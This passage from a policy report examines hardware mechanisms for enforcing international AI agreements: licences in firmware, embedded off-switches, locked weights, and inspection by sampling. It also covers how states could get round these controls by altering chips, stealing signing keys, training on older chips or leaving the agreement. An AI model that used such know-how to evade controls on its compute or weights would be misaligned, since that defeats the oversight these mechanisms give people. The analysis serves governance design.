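|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval of training | A new training run | A run already under way | Speculative; no prototype |
| Expiring licences in firmware | Any work, once the allowance runs out | A chip with licences in store | Up to a year of research; easy to tamper with |
| Locked weights | Use on unauthorised chips | Misuse by the developer | One to five years of research |
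| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whatever the agreed rules forbid | Work on chips without them | Several years of research |

### Physical possession and stolen keys

The state that hosts a data centre possesses its chips. Ansari expects a well-equipped government to be able to open a chip, probe it and even edit its circuits. But altering a whole data centre's chips this way would be slow. If 100 specialists could each alter one chip a day, 100,000 chips would take 1,000 working days.

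*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to make each chip harder to alter. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator, and each one prevents an essential operation unless it has a current authorisation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. Ansari considers this estimate too low once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

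These calculations apply to a state that wants to free all its chips. A state that wants only the model's weights may need to defeat just one device, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Shared licences therefore protect better against large-scale misuse of a data centre than against theft of the model inside it.

A government could also tamper with chips during manufacture, which Ansari considers the greater danger. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>), but only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a single compromised device. Inspection is therefore much more likely to detect sabotage of a whole production line than a single chip meant for copying weights.

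Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for an accelerator, which would work only when the two processors' outputs matched. This would stop either bloc from using a hidden weakness in its own processor to escape the rules, but a bloc could probably still use one to cause a mismatch and shut down the other's accelerators.

Thieves might instead steal the signing keys and forge licences. With a threshold scheme, they would have to steal keys from several states. The remedy after a theft depends on where the chip stores the matching public keys. According to Ansari, the embedded off-switches store them in read-only memory, so no firmware signer can replace them. But the owners could not replace them after a theft either, and forged licences would work for the life of the chip. Keys stored in firmware can be replaced, but whoever signs the firmware could then replace them too.

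States also have political reasons to refuse such chips. Ansari notes that the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, would initially control remote disablement, and that many other countries would find this unacceptable. China summoned NVIDIA over a suspected kill switch. Sharing control among several states might reduce the objection, but nobody has worked out the details yet.

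### Training elsewhere and leaving the agreement

A state that objects to the controls can train its model on chips that lack them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that accelerators already in use, including some too old for attestation, would stay outside any such system for a long time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the forefront of AI development, from when a manufacturer begins work. Controls added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to remove.

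Newer training methods could also make inspection harder. Ansari reports that companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest models are far bigger, and it is unclear whether these methods can work at that scale. If they can, a state could spread an illicit training run over many small sites, leaving no large data centre for inspectors to find.

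Forethought proposes making the joint project so large that nobody outside could match it, with training runs perhaps three or ten times bigger than they would otherwise be. Countries that trained advanced models on their own would lose their share of the profits and all AI-related trade. This might well deter a middle-sized country, but it would do less to deter the United States, which would host half the project and have most of the computers outside it.

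Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when a state would stay in an agreement. Give staying a value of 1, let w be the value of winning an unrestricted race, c the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the state which leaves first goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. The state stays if

w × (1 − c) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the state stays as long as its chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie admit that the model somewhat overstates the case for staying, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe.

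A country with three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity might estimate its chances as higher than either limit. The others could then offer it better terms. If better terms raised the value of staying from 1 to 1.2, the limit in the first example would rise from 74 to 89 percent. Forethought's proposal to give the United States 52 percent of the votes is an offer of this kind, and a right to block decryption could be another.
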